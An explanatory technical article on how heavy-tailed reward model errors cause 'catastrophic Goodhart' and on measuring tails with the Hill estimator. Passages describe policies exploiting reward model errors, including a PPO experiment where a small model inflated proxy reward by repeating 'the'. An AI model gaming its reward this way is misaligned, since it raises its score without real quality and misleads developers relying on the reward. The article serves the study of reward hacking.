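# Measuring how heavy-tailed reward models are, with the Hill estimator and adversarial search

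## What is the tail of a reward model, and when is it heavy?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score. Developers train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to steer a language model toward responses that people would prefer. The scores contain errors, and the result of the steering depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, a language model's scores can keep rising while its responses get no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) named this outcome after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To study the tail, researchers either sample many responses and examine the largest scores, often with a statistic called the Hill estimator, or search for texts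 that score far above any sampled response.

### Training on comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to grade either one, so the training data consist of pairs in which a judge chose one response and rejected the other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers take a language model, add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and fit the whole network to the pairs. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

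σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% probability of being preferred, rising to 88% for 2 points and 99.3% for 5. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs, so the loss shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Scores of 3 and 1 imply the same 88% as scores of 103 and 101, and the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects downstream, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. (The arbitrary constant also makes trouble for any estimator that works with ratios of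 scores.)

Very high reward scores are largely extrapolation from the training data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A model with two billion parameters gave "LOVE" 4.56, near the top of its ranking, and "massacres" −9.31. Taken literally, that gap of 13.9 means odds of about a million to one that a person would prefer "LOVE". Human comparisons could hardly establish such odds, and the training loss does little to constrain them. When the preferred answer leads by 10, the loss is already below 0.00005, so the comparisons have almost no effect on whether the model learns a lead of 10 or 20.

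### Score, value and error

Let U be the proxy reward, meaning the score that the reward model gives, and V the true utility, meaning the quality that people actually want. The error X is whatever separates them:

U = V + X.

If a response deserves a score V of 2 and receives a 5, the error X is 3. The arbitrary constant in the score can be included in X without harm. The difficulty is that nobody can observe V or X, so experimenters usually substitute a stronger reward model's score for V. For example, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with a larger one trained on far more data, whose score they called the gold reward. This substitute is workable, though the larger model also makes errors.

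### The base policy and two ways of leaving it

A policy assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Any language model is a policy in this sense, and the base policy, π₀, is the language model before optimisation. To measure how far a new policy π has moved from it, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses and natural logarithms give a result in nats. Suppose the base policy produces a good and a bad response with probability ½ each, and the new policy produces the good one with probability 15/16. The divergence is (15/16) log(15/8) + (1/16) log(1/8), or about 0.46 nats. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning commonly maximise the expected score minus a multiple of this divergence, E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀), in the hope that a policy close to the base policy will stay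 where the reward model is reliable.

Best-of-N needs no training of the language model. It draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example above, best-of-4 yields exactly the new policy, because it returns the bad response only when all four draws are bad, which has probability 1/16. Many papers gave the divergence of best-of-N from the base policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound. In the two-response example, the bound is 0.64 nats at N = 4, while the true divergence is 0.46. As N grows, the bound increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The bound is close to the true divergence when every single response is very improbable and N is not too large, as with long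 texts. The divergence is then about 3.6 nats for best-of-100 and about 5.9 for best-of-1000.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail function of a random quantity, F̄(x), is the probability that the quantity exceeds x. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition: a distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

A heavy tail eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Formally, e^(tx)F̄(x) must grow without bound for every t > 0, where F̄(x) is the probability of a score above x. A distribution that fails this condition for even one t is light-tailed. The exponential distribution with F̄(x) = e^(−x) fails it because the product is e^((t−1)x), which grows when t is 2 but shrinks to zero when t is ½. A normal tail falls roughly as e^(−x²/2) and fails for every t. Adding a constant c to all scores only multiplies the limit by e^(tc), so a reward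 model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect whether its tail is heavy.

The table compares four distributions, measuring each in standard deviations above its own mean. The exponential has rate 1, the lognormal is e^Z with Z standard normal, and the power law has F̄(x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1. The last column gives the value that one draw in a thousand exceeds, which is roughly what best-of-1000 reaches.

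| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 5 s.d. | Chance of exceeding 10 s.d. | Height exceeded once in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.1 s.d. |
| Exponential | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 s.d. |
| Lognormal | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.4 s.d. |
| Power law, α = 3 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 s.d. |

A draw ten standard deviations above the mean is practically impossible for the normal distribution. It happens about once in 60,000 draws for the exponential and about once in a thousand for the two heavy-tailed distributions. Those two also look very similar, and a draw five standard deviations above the mean is slightly more likely for the lognormal than for the other.

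The lognormal and the power law nevertheless have different kinds of tail. The lognormal tail function is roughly e^(−(log x)²/2), up to a slowly changing factor. Multiplying it by e^(tx) gives an exponent of tx − (log x)²/2, which goes to infinity for every positive t because x grows faster than (log x)². The lognormal is therefore heavy-tailed. Multiplying the same tail function by x^α, which would exactly cancel the decay of a power law with exponent α, gives an exponent of α log x − (log x)²/2, which goes to minus infinity for every α. So the lognormal falls faster than every power law and more slowly than every exponential. A draw a hundred standard deviations up is about forty times as likely under the power law in the table as under the lognormal, but a sample of a few thousand scores contains almost no scores that high.

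For a power-law tail, where F̄(x) is close to a constant times x^(−α) at large x, the exponent α is called the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, uses the inverse, ξ = 1/α, called the extreme value index, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The power law in the table has ξ = 1/3. On a plot of log probability against log x, it is a straight line of slope −3, whereas the lognormal's curve keeps getting steeper, from a slope of about −2.8 at five standard deviations to −3.4 at ten and −5.6 at a hundred. The lognormal's slope steepens without limit, so its ξ is 0, as it is for the normal and the exponential. A positive ξ therefore implies a heavy tail, but a tail with ξ = 0 can also be heavy, as the lognormal's is.

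Zhang and colleagues use a scale that distinguishes some of these cases. They call a variable sub-Weibull with parameter θ if the chance that its absolute value exceeds x is at most 2·exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some constant K. A normal tail has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow for heavy tails, although the lognormal and the power laws are too heavy to satisfy the bound for any positive θ.

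Their experiments also show that the ranking of responses does not determine how heavy the tail is. They raised the size of each score to a power κ and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the responses, so best-of-N picks the same winner, but it gives a score with a normal-like tail θ = 2/κ, which is ¼ when κ is 8. Heaviness depends on the numerical scale of the scores, which affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-N.

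### A tail belongs to a source of outputs

A reward model is a fixed function from texts to numbers, so its scores have a distribution only when something supplies the texts. The same function can have a light tail under one source of texts and a heavy tail under another. For example, consider a crude reward that counts the tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) in a response. If a policy ends its response after each token with probability 1/100, the chance of a score above n is 0.99^n, which is a light, exponential tail. If the probability of stopping after the nth token is instead 3/n once n is above 3, the chance falls as n^(−3), which is a heavy, power-law tail.

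The measured tail of a real reward model also depends on where the scored texts come from. Kwa and colleagues used one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat and sequences of random tokens. The scores looked approximately normal for the chat model's texts, but the evidence was ambiguous for the random tokens. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the chat model result, which is reasonable because nobody would start optimising from a policy that emits random tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found a heavier upper tail in the scores of a policy they had trained, under a KL penalty, to exploit a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense. This result does not show that the base policy's scores were heavy-tailed before optimisation, which is the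 condition in the theory of catastrophic Goodhart.

The tail also depends on the prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing among sampled responses, estimates a separate tail for each prompt. Pooling scores from many prompts gives a different distribution, which also reflects any constant the reward model adds for each prompt.

### A finite set has a largest score

Strictly speaking, an ordinary reward model cannot have a heavy tail. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so it can produce only finitely many texts, and their scores have a maximum. Above that maximum, the tail function F̄(x) is zero, so e^(tx) · F̄(x) is also zero and the tail is light by definition.

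If responses are very short, one can find a reward model's maximum score by scoring them all. Christian and colleagues did this for every possible one-token response, about 256,000 of them for reward models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. But ten tokens from the larger vocabulary already allow about 10^54 responses, and Kwa and colleagues put the number of sequences in their own problem at more than 10^2000. A maximum still exists for longer responses, but nobody can find it by enumeration, and it may be far above any score in a sample.

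Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Suppose the probability that a score exceeds x follows the power law x^(−3), but the distribution is cut off at 1,000. The removed scores had a total probability of one in a billion, so best-of-1000 would have drawn one in about one of every million runs. For best-of-1000, the truncated and unlimited distributions are practically the same, so calling the truncated one light-tailed would be correct but not useful. If the cutoff were 5, the removed scores would have had a probability of 1 in 125. The cutoff would then affect almost every run of best-of-1000, and the power law would be a poor description.

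Some reward models have a ceiling by design. *Best-of-Tails* uses scores between 0 and 1 and assumes that the probability of a score falling within u of 1 is about u^(1/κ). The reciprocal of the gap between the score and 1 then has a power-law tail with ξ = κ, though the paper calls κ the tail index. About 1% of responses score within 0.01 of the ceiling when κ = 1, and about 10% do when κ = 2. Because κ measures how concentrated scores are near a fixed limit, a large value doesn't suggest that scores could grow without bound, and κ isn't comparable with a ξ estimated from unbounded scores.

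## Why does the tail of the error matter when a reward is optimised?

A response can get a very high score because it is very good or because the reward model badly overrated it. Suppose that V and X are independent and that a response scores U = 10. If both have standard normal distributions, an even split (V = 5, X = 5) is e^25, or about 70 billion, times as likely as an all-error split (V = 0, X = 10). Normal densities fall so steeply that one extreme value is much rarer than two moderate ones together. If both follow the power law with α = 3, whose density falls as x^(−4), a lopsided split (V = 1, X = 9) is about 60 times as likely as the even one. The exponential distribution is the boundary between these two cases, since it makes every split of 10 equally likely.

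*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a May 2023 blog post, drew this contrast and introduced the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case in which X has the heavier tail and very high scores are almost all error. The post treated optimisation as selecting responses that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues developed the post and its sequels into their 2024 paper, which adds the more realistic case of a policy trained under a KL penalty and has six theorems covering the two cases.

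### A large gain for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. Here Q is the distribution of scores under the base policy. For every target M and every ε > 0, the proof constructs a distribution P whose mean is above M and whose divergence KL(P‖Q) is below ε.

We shift the scores so that their mean under Q is zero, and choose a gain c and a threshold t larger than c. Under Q, a score exceeds t with probability F̄(t). To construct P, we multiply the probabilities of all scores above t by a common factor so that they add up to c/t, and shrink all other probabilities evenly so that the total stays at 1.

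If t is large enough, c/t is greater than F̄(t). The change then moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from scores up to t, which average less than zero, to scores above t, which average more than t. The mean therefore rises by at least

t · (c/t − F̄(t)) = c − t·F̄(t).

Because Q has a finite mean, t·F̄(t) goes to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least c in the limit.

The divergence is easy to compute because the ratio of P to Q takes only two values:

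KL(P‖Q) = (1 − c/t)·log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))] + (c/t)·log[(c/t)/F̄(t)].

As t grows, 1 − c/t and 1 − F̄(t) both approach 1, so the first term of the sum goes to zero. The second term is at most −(c/t)·log F̄(t), because c/t is less than 1. Because Q is heavy-tailed, for any a > 0, F̄(t) > e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then −log F̄(t) < at, so the second term is less than (c/t)·at = ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

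The table shows this construction with c = 10 for four distributions. The last column gives the lowest divergence at which any method could raise the mean by 10.

| Scores under the base policy | Cost and gain at t = 1,000 | Cost and gain at t = 100,000 | Lowest cost of a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.15 nats for 15.0 | 0.0024 nats for 15.0 | as close to 0 as desired |
| Lognormal | 0.21 nats for 11.6 | 0.0059 nats for 10.9 | as close to 0 as desired |
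| Exponential, rate 1 | 9.9 nats for 10.0 | 10.0 nats for 10.0 | 7.6 nats |
| Standard normal | 5,000 nats for 10.0 | 500,000 nats for 10.0 | 50 nats |

Under the power law, one in a billion of the base policy's responses scores above 1,000. In the new distribution one in a hundred does, so the probabilities of those scores rise by a factor of ten million. This adds 0.01 × log(10⁷), about 0.16 nats, to the KL divergence, and the slight reduction in all other probabilities subtracts 0.01. The total, 0.15 nats, is less than the 0.19 nats for best-of-2 on long texts. The gain is 15 and not 10 because scores above a threshold t average 1.5t under this power law. Raising the threshold to 100,000 gives the same gain with about a sixtieth of the divergence.

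The KL divergence needed per unit of gain in the mean is roughly −log F̄(t)/t, the rarity in nats of a score above t, divided by t. As t grows, this ratio falls to zero for a heavy tail, stays near 1 for the exponential, and grows as t/2 for the normal. Raising the mean of a normal through very high thresholds therefore takes a very large KL divergence for each unit of gain.

### Light tails limit the gain

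Theorem 2 implies that a light-tailed Q allows only a limited gain for a given divergence, and that the gain shrinks to zero with the divergence. The smallest divergence for a given mean comes from an exponential tilt, which multiplies Q by e^(λx) for some λ > 0 and rescales the result to add up to 1. Tilting a normal distribution just moves it to the right, and the largest gain possible with a divergence of d nats is √(2d) standard deviations. A divergence of 0.15 nats, which gave a gain of 15 under the power law, gives at most 0.55 standard deviations here.

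Theorem 3 extends the construction from distributions of scores to language models. It relies on the fact that adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and that the score depends only on the finished response. In the power-law example with t = 1,000, the construction multiplies the base policy's probability of each finished response by ten million if its score is above 1,000 and by 0.99 otherwise. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores. A language model can produce the new distribution token by token if it gives each next token its probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

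Catastrophic Goodhart follows from these results when V has a light tail but errors give U a heavy one. By Theorem 3, some policies have arbitrarily high E[U] and a divergence close to zero. By Theorem 2, applied to V, their expected utility must be close to the base policy's. For example, if V is standard normal, a policy with a divergence of 0.0024 nats cannot raise E[V] by more than 0.07. Theorems 1 to 3 hold whether or not X and V are independent.

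### Would training find such a policy?

Theorem 3 proves only that bad policies exist. When scores are heavy-tailed, the usual objective E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) has no maximum for any β, because E[U] can grow while the penalty shrinks. The outcome therefore depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence is more likely to grow along with the reward than to go to zero. If it does grow, V may grow too.

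Extreme scores can also be hard to reach in practice, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples, and in the power-law example one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Training could still reach such scores gradually if somewhat overrated responses led toward wildly overrated ones, but developers who looked at the logs would then have a good chance of noticing them.

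Kwa and colleagues are more worried about a common variant in which developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. With the divergence fixed, the policy can exploit larger errors only if it does so less often or lets quality fall. Once E[U] is already large, exploiting errors less often gives up a lot of reward, while letting quality fall gives up very little. They therefore expect E[V] to end up near its base value, though their argument is informal.

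Kwa and colleagues also tested the idea in an experiment designed to make the failure easy to reach. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and set a KL target of 0.5. An ordinary reward model's score served as V, and they added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they used it a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. Training can therefore find a heavy-tailed error when the policy can approach it one word at a time. The experiment doesn't show whether real reward models have such errors, because the researchers added this one by hand. They also point out that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

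### The gap in Theorem 4

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case. If X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution, then the expected utility of the optimal policy is supposed to go to infinity as β goes to zero, so weakening the penalty should produce better and better responses.

As printed, the theorem is false because it omits the assumption that X and V are independent. If V is standard normal and X = −2V, both are light-tailed, but U = −V, so the optimal policy makes V as low as possible. Kwa and colleagues list independence as a requirement of Theorem 4 when they discuss limitations, so its omission from the statement looks like an oversight.

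The printed proof has a more serious problem. It splits responses at the median score m of the optimal policy and derives the inequality

E[V] ≥ ½·E[V | U < m] + ½·E[V].

It then concludes that E[V] goes to infinity because the last term does. But the last term is half of E[V] itself, so the argument is circular. Rearranging the inequality shows only that E[V] is at least E[V | U < m], which does not establish whether E[V] goes to infinity.

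A different argument still proves most of the theorem. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this factor equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). If X and V are independent, the X factor cancels from the distribution of V, which becomes the base distribution weighted by e^(V/β). If V is standard normal under the base policy, its mean under the optimal policy is 1/β, which goes to infinity as β goes to zero, as the theorem states.

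This repair works only if the average of e^(U/β) is finite for every β. The exponential distribution is light-tailed but doesn't meet that condition. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with rate 1, E[V] rises toward 1 as β falls toward 1. When β is 1 or less, the average of e^(U/β) is infinite and no optimal policy exists. Theorem 4 therefore needs both independence and tails that fall faster than every exponential.

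### Selecting responses above a threshold

Theorems 5 and 6 return to the setting of the 2023 post, in which optimisation means keeping only responses with U ≥ t. Both theorems require X and V to be independent. The original proofs are in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the post's technical sequel.

A response of quality v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v, which has probability F̄_X(t − v), where F̄_X is the tail function of the error. A response with V = 5 is therefore F̄_X(t − 5)/F̄_X(t) times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. If the error follows the power law with α = 3, this ratio is 1.015 at t = 1,000 and approaches 1 as t grows. If the error is exponential with rate 1, the ratio is e^5, or about 148, at every threshold. If the error is standard normal, the ratio is already about 4 × 10¹⁶ at t = 10.

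Theorem 5 deals with heavy-tailed error. It assumes that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does. (In effect, the sum is large only when one of the two is large.) It also assumes that V has a finite mean and a tail lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Then

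E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so very strict selection yields no more utility than no selection. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues divide the values of V into four ranges. Near the centre, selection hardly changes the relative probabilities of different values, as the ratio of 1.015 illustrates. Very low values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer. Values near t or above it are too rare to matter because V has the lighter tail. For values in between, V and X would both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than a single very large error. If V has the heavier tail by the same margin, X and V swap roles and the selected responses really are good.

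Theorem 6 requires F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) to go to zero, as it does for normal error. If V also has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | X + V ≥ t] goes to infinity, whatever kind of tail V has. Exponential error meets neither theorem's conditions, because F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) is always e^(−1).

Kwa and colleagues checked the predictions by simulating best-of-N with N up to 65,536. Wherever X had a finite standard deviation, they gave V twice that standard deviation, so most of the variation in ordinary scores came from real quality. With normal error, the winner's utility kept rising with N. With lognormal or Student-t error (the Student-t distribution has power-law tails), utility rose at first, then began to fall around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never noticeably raised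 utility.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* also shows that, under independence, selection can never reduce expected utility below its base value. For any fixed error x, the condition U ≥ t requires V to be at least t − x, which cannot lower the average of V. The "catastrophic" outcome is therefore wasted effort, which is milder than the word can suggest. Selection can do worse than random choice if the error depends on the utility, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works out examples without the independence assumption.

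### Three outcomes for best-of-N

The case that Theorems 5 and 6 leave out has its own outcome. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-N as N grows, when V is bounded and X is independent of it. With normal error, expected utility keeps rising toward the highest possible value. With Laplace error, which has an exponential tail on each side, it levels off. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the prior mean, the average utility of a single random response.

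Their argument uses what they call the hazard slope of the error,

ψ(x) = −(d/dx) log p(x),

where p is the error's probability density. The slope measures how many nats of probability one more unit of error costs. Take a response with a very high score s. If its utility were one unit higher, the error would only need to be one unit smaller to produce the same score, and that smaller error is more probable by a factor of about e^(ψ(s)). A steep slope therefore makes high utility a much better explanation of the score. A slope near zero makes all levels of utility equally good explanations, so the score gives no information about V.

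As N grows, the winning score goes to infinity, and only the limit of the slope matters. Gui and colleagues call this limit λ⋆ and prove that the winner's expected utility approaches

E[V·e^(λ⋆V)] / E[e^(λ⋆V)],

with both averages taken over the base policy. When λ⋆ = 0, the expression is simply E[V]. When λ⋆ is infinite, as for normal error, the limit is the largest possible value of V. For Laplace error with scale b, λ⋆ is 1/b and the result lies strictly between the two.

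Suppose half of all responses are correct (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). The table gives the probability that a response is correct, given its score, for three standard distributions of the error.

| Score | Normal error, s.d. 1 | Laplace error, b = 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

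With Laplace error, all scores above 1 are equally good evidence that a response is correct, so raising the winning score further doesn't help. With Student-t error, a score of 3 is better evidence than a score of 100, so best-of-N has an optimal N, which Gui and colleagues put at 11 for this example.

These three outcomes are compatible with the two-way split between heavy and light tails. Gui and colleagues show that λ⋆ is also the limiting slope of −log F̄(x), which is the divergence required per unit of gain in the proof of Theorem 1. Whenever the limit exists, a tail is heavy if λ⋆ is zero and light if it is positive. This split determines whether a policy can raise the proxy reward with almost no divergence. The utility that optimisation can achieve also depends on the size of λ⋆, which can be finite or infinite for a light tail. If λ⋆ is positive but finite, the gains described in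 Theorem 1 are impossible, but utility still levels off. This happened in the example with exponential error and a KL penalty, where E[V] approached a limit of 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found the plateau in a special case. They let V be uniform between 0 and 1 and the error exponential. If the error has rate 1, strict selection raises the average of V from 0.5 to 0.58, where it stays under further selection. With power-law error, the average first rises and then falls back to 0.5, and the score and V become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items. A low-quality item needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and the larger the required error, the more a power-law error that meets the requirement tends to exceed it. The worse items that pass therefore have higher scores on average.

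El-Mhamdi and Hoang wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to prove a direct link between Goodhart's law and the tail of the error. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* had appeared 17 months before the date on their paper. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang report that their paper had stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it mentioned YouTube, so who was first is less clear than the dates suggest.

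All these limits describe N going to infinity, and the differences can be too small to see at practical values of N. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 with uniformly distributed utility. With Student-t errors of between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, utility clearly fell at every correlation between score and utility that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, utility had not fallen by N = 512, although that tail is also a power law and utility must eventually return to the prior mean. The effect can also be hard to see when heavy-tailed errors are rare. If one response in a million receives a heavy-tailed error and all the others receive normal errors, utility still returns to the prior mean as N goes to infinity, but the expected utility of best-of-1000 changes by at most a thousandth of the range of V.

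## How does the Hill estimator measure a tail?

The Hill estimator uses the largest scores in a sample to estimate ξ, the extreme value index. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, assumed a particular form only for the tail, so the rest of the distribution can have any shape.

### From a power law to an average of logs

Suppose that F̄(x) = C·x^(−α) for every x above some positive threshold u. For a score X above u, the ratio X/u then has the tail function

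P(X/u > y | X > u) = C(uy)^(−α) / (C·u^(−α)) = y^(−α), for y ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto distribution, an exact power law. C and u have cancelled, so α is the only unknown. The logarithm Z = log(X/u) exceeds z when the ratio X/u exceeds e^z, which has probability e^(−αz). So Z is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α = ξ, and we can measure the tail by estimating this mean.

With k scores above u and log ratios z₁, …, z_k, the log-likelihood of ξ is

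−k·log ξ − (z₁ + … + z_k)/ξ.

Its derivative is zero when ξ equals the average of the z's, so the average is the maximum-likelihood estimate. In practice nobody knows u. Researchers choose k instead and use the next largest score as the threshold. If X₍₁₎ ≥ X₍₂₎ ≥ … are the scores in descending order, the Hill estimator is

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1, …, k.

Some texts, including *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, divide by the kth largest value. The last term is then zero, so the result is (k − 1)/k times the estimate that the formula above gives for k − 1.

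The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the average of k log ratios has a standard error of ξ/√k. The tail index estimate is α̂ = 1/ξ̂, with a standard error of roughly α/√k. Taking the inverse biases the estimate upward. Under an exact power law, α̂ averages α·k/(k − 1), which is 25% too high at k = 5.

### A worked example

Suppose the ten largest of 1,000 scores are 40, 16, 15, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8.7, 8 and 7.8. With k = 5, the threshold is the sixth largest score, 10. Dividing the five larger scores by 10 gives ratios of 4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, whose logs are 1.386, 0.470, 0.405, 0.182 and 0.095. The logs add up to 2.539, and dividing by k gives ξ̂ = 0.51, so α̂ = 1.97.

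The standard error is 0.51/√5, or 0.23. With so few scores the estimate is noticeably skewed, so a better basis for an interval is the exact result that 2kξ̂/ξ has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 1.56 for ξ, or 0.64 to 4.0 for α. Five scores are therefore too few to tell whether the distribution has a finite variance, or even a finite mean.

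The uncertainty in α matters most for extrapolation. Five of the 1,000 scores exceed 10, so the fitted power law puts the chance of a score above 100 at 0.005 × 10^(−1.97), or about one in 19,000. Across the interval for α, that chance ranges from one in two million to one in 870.

### The Hill plot

A Hill plot shows the estimate for every k. In the example, the estimates for k = 1 to 9 are 0.92, 0.52, 0.57, 0.52, 0.51, 0.53, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48. A reader looks for a stretch where the line is roughly level and takes its height as the estimate, which is about 0.5 here.

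Rearranging the sum shows that the estimate is the average of the scaled gaps i·log(X₍ᵢ₎/X₍ᵢ₊₁₎) for i from 1 to k. Under an exact power law, these gaps are independent exponential variables with mean ξ. The plot is then a running average of independent variables, so it typically jumps about at small k and becomes smoother as k grows. Some of this smoothness comes from shared data. The estimates at k = 100 and k = 120 have a correlation of 0.91, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation.

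In a level stretch, different thresholds give about the same average log ratio. If the stretch is too long to be an accident, a power law with ξ equal to that average describes the scores in that range, but it may fail above the largest score in the sample.

Real tails usually approach a power law only gradually, so the estimate becomes biased as k grows and the threshold u moves down into the body of the distribution. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* models such tails as F̄(x) ≈ c·x^(−α)(1 + d·x^(−β)) and derives a bias of about −dβu^(−β)/(α(α + β)). For the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, α = 3, β = 2 and d = −3.6, so the bias is about 0.48/u². The table shows approximate values for 1,000 draws from this distribution, whose true ξ is 0.33. The total error is √(bias² + standard error²).

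| k | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error, ξ/√k | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The best k is between 20 and 50, or 2% to 5% of the sample. At k = 200 the standard error is small, but the estimate is almost twice the true value.

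The useful part of a plot can therefore be a narrow strip at the left. In *How to Make a Hill Plot*, Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000) showed the ordinary plot for 5,000 draws from a distribution with ξ = 5 and judged the true value practically impossible to read from it. They recommend also plotting k on a logarithmic scale, which in a sample of 5,000 gives half the width of the plot to values of k up to about 70. They proved that the logarithmic version stays near the true ξ for a larger share of its length for most textbook power-law tails, and that the ordinary version does better for an exact Pareto distribution. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, they advise making both plots. The *Tutorial on Statistical Computing on Extremes with R* also suggests restricting k to between about 20 and 500 and smoothing the line with a moving window.

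### Choosing k by rule

Choosing k from a plot is subjective, and several methods automate the choice. One, the double bootstrap, looks for the k with the smallest mean squared error. That error depends on the unknown ξ, so the method uses a second property of exponential variables, that the mean of their squares is twice the square of their mean. If M is the average of the squared log ratios, M − 2ξ̂² should be near zero when the power law holds. Like the error of ξ̂, this difference is noisy at small k and biased at large k, but calculating it does not require knowing ξ. In the worked example, M is 0.47 and 2ξ̂² is 0.52.

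Rohan (2026) describes the steps in a software manual, *Estimators and Algorithms for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*. The program draws many resamples of a size n₁ smaller than n and finds the k₁ that minimises the average of (M − 2ξ̂²)². It repeats this at a still smaller size n₂ to find k₂, then extrapolates to the full sample. For example, if n is 10,000, n₁ is 4,000 and n₂ is 1,600, each size is 2.5 times the next. If k₁ = 60 and k₂ = 36, growth at the same rate would give k₁²/k₂ = 100 for the full sample. The k that is best for the substitute is too large for the Hill estimator, so a correction factor, about 0.32 here, reduces it to 32.

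A simpler rule, PLFIT, fits a Pareto distribution to the top k scores for each k. It picks the k with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) found in *Scale-free Networks Well Done* that PLFIT did about as well as estimators using the double bootstrap on distributions close to a pure power law, and significantly worse on others.

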